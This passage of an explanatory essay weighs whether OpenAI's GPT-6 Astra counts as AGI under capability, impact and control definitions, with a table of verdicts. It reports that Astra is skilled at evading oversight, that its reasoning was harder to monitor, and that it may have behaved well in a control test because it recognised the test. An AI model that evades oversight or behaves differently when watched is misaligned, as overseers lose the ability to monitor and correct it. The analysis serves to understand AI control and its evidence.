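GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how these kinds of evidence lead to different verdicts on one model.

Nobody has shown that Astra meets any of the main definitions of AGI, despite Greg Brockman's remarks. No company had an alarm for AGI, but OpenAI had one for hacking ability, and Astra set it off. OpenAI announced the pause on 7 August and presented the model to the press on 3 September. The alarm delayed the model and led to stronger safeguards, but didn't prevent its release.

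Under an impact definition, Astra is below the threshold, or at least nobody could show otherwise. Economists had found only small effects from all AI systems together. To isolate Astra's effect, they would have to compare firms that used it with similar firms that didn't, probably for a year or more. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, too soon for such a study to have made much progress. Economists are unlikely to be able to show that any single model has crossed an impact threshold while companies replace their models this quickly.

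Astra does not meet a control definition that requires an actual loss of human control, since OpenAI can still restrict or withdraw the model. The evidence is incomplete for a definition that requires only the ability to take control. Astra is skilled at hacking and evading oversight, but those skills are far from showing that it could keep control against determined opposition.

If the threshold is a lack of assurance that humans can control a system, the evidence on Astra is mixed. Astra did far better than its predecessor in the test that OpenAI based on the July breach. But its written reasoning was harder to monitor, and it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. These results could satisfy someone who wanted only reasonable evidence of control, but not someone who wanted Aguirre's guarantee.

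| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Evidence that decides | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: AGI | Not shown | Comparison with skilled people across many tasks | None |
| Capability: hacking | Over OpenAI's threshold | OpenAI's internal tests | "Critical" level, August 2026 |
| Impact | Not shown | Output, employment and adoption | None |
| Control: an event | Below | Incident records | None |
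| Control: an ability | Unclear | Tests of hacking, deception and evasion | None at OpenAI |
| Control: missing assurance | Depends on the standard of proof | Performance of monitors, and the developer's argument | None at OpenAI |

If Astra had been a Google model, it would probably have reached the level for stealth and situational awareness in Google's framework, because its hacking skill and ability to evade oversight would have made it hard to rule out that it might undermine human control. Google would then have had to assess the risk and perhaps monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI was already monitoring Astra's reasoning without such a threshold, so having one might have changed little in practice.
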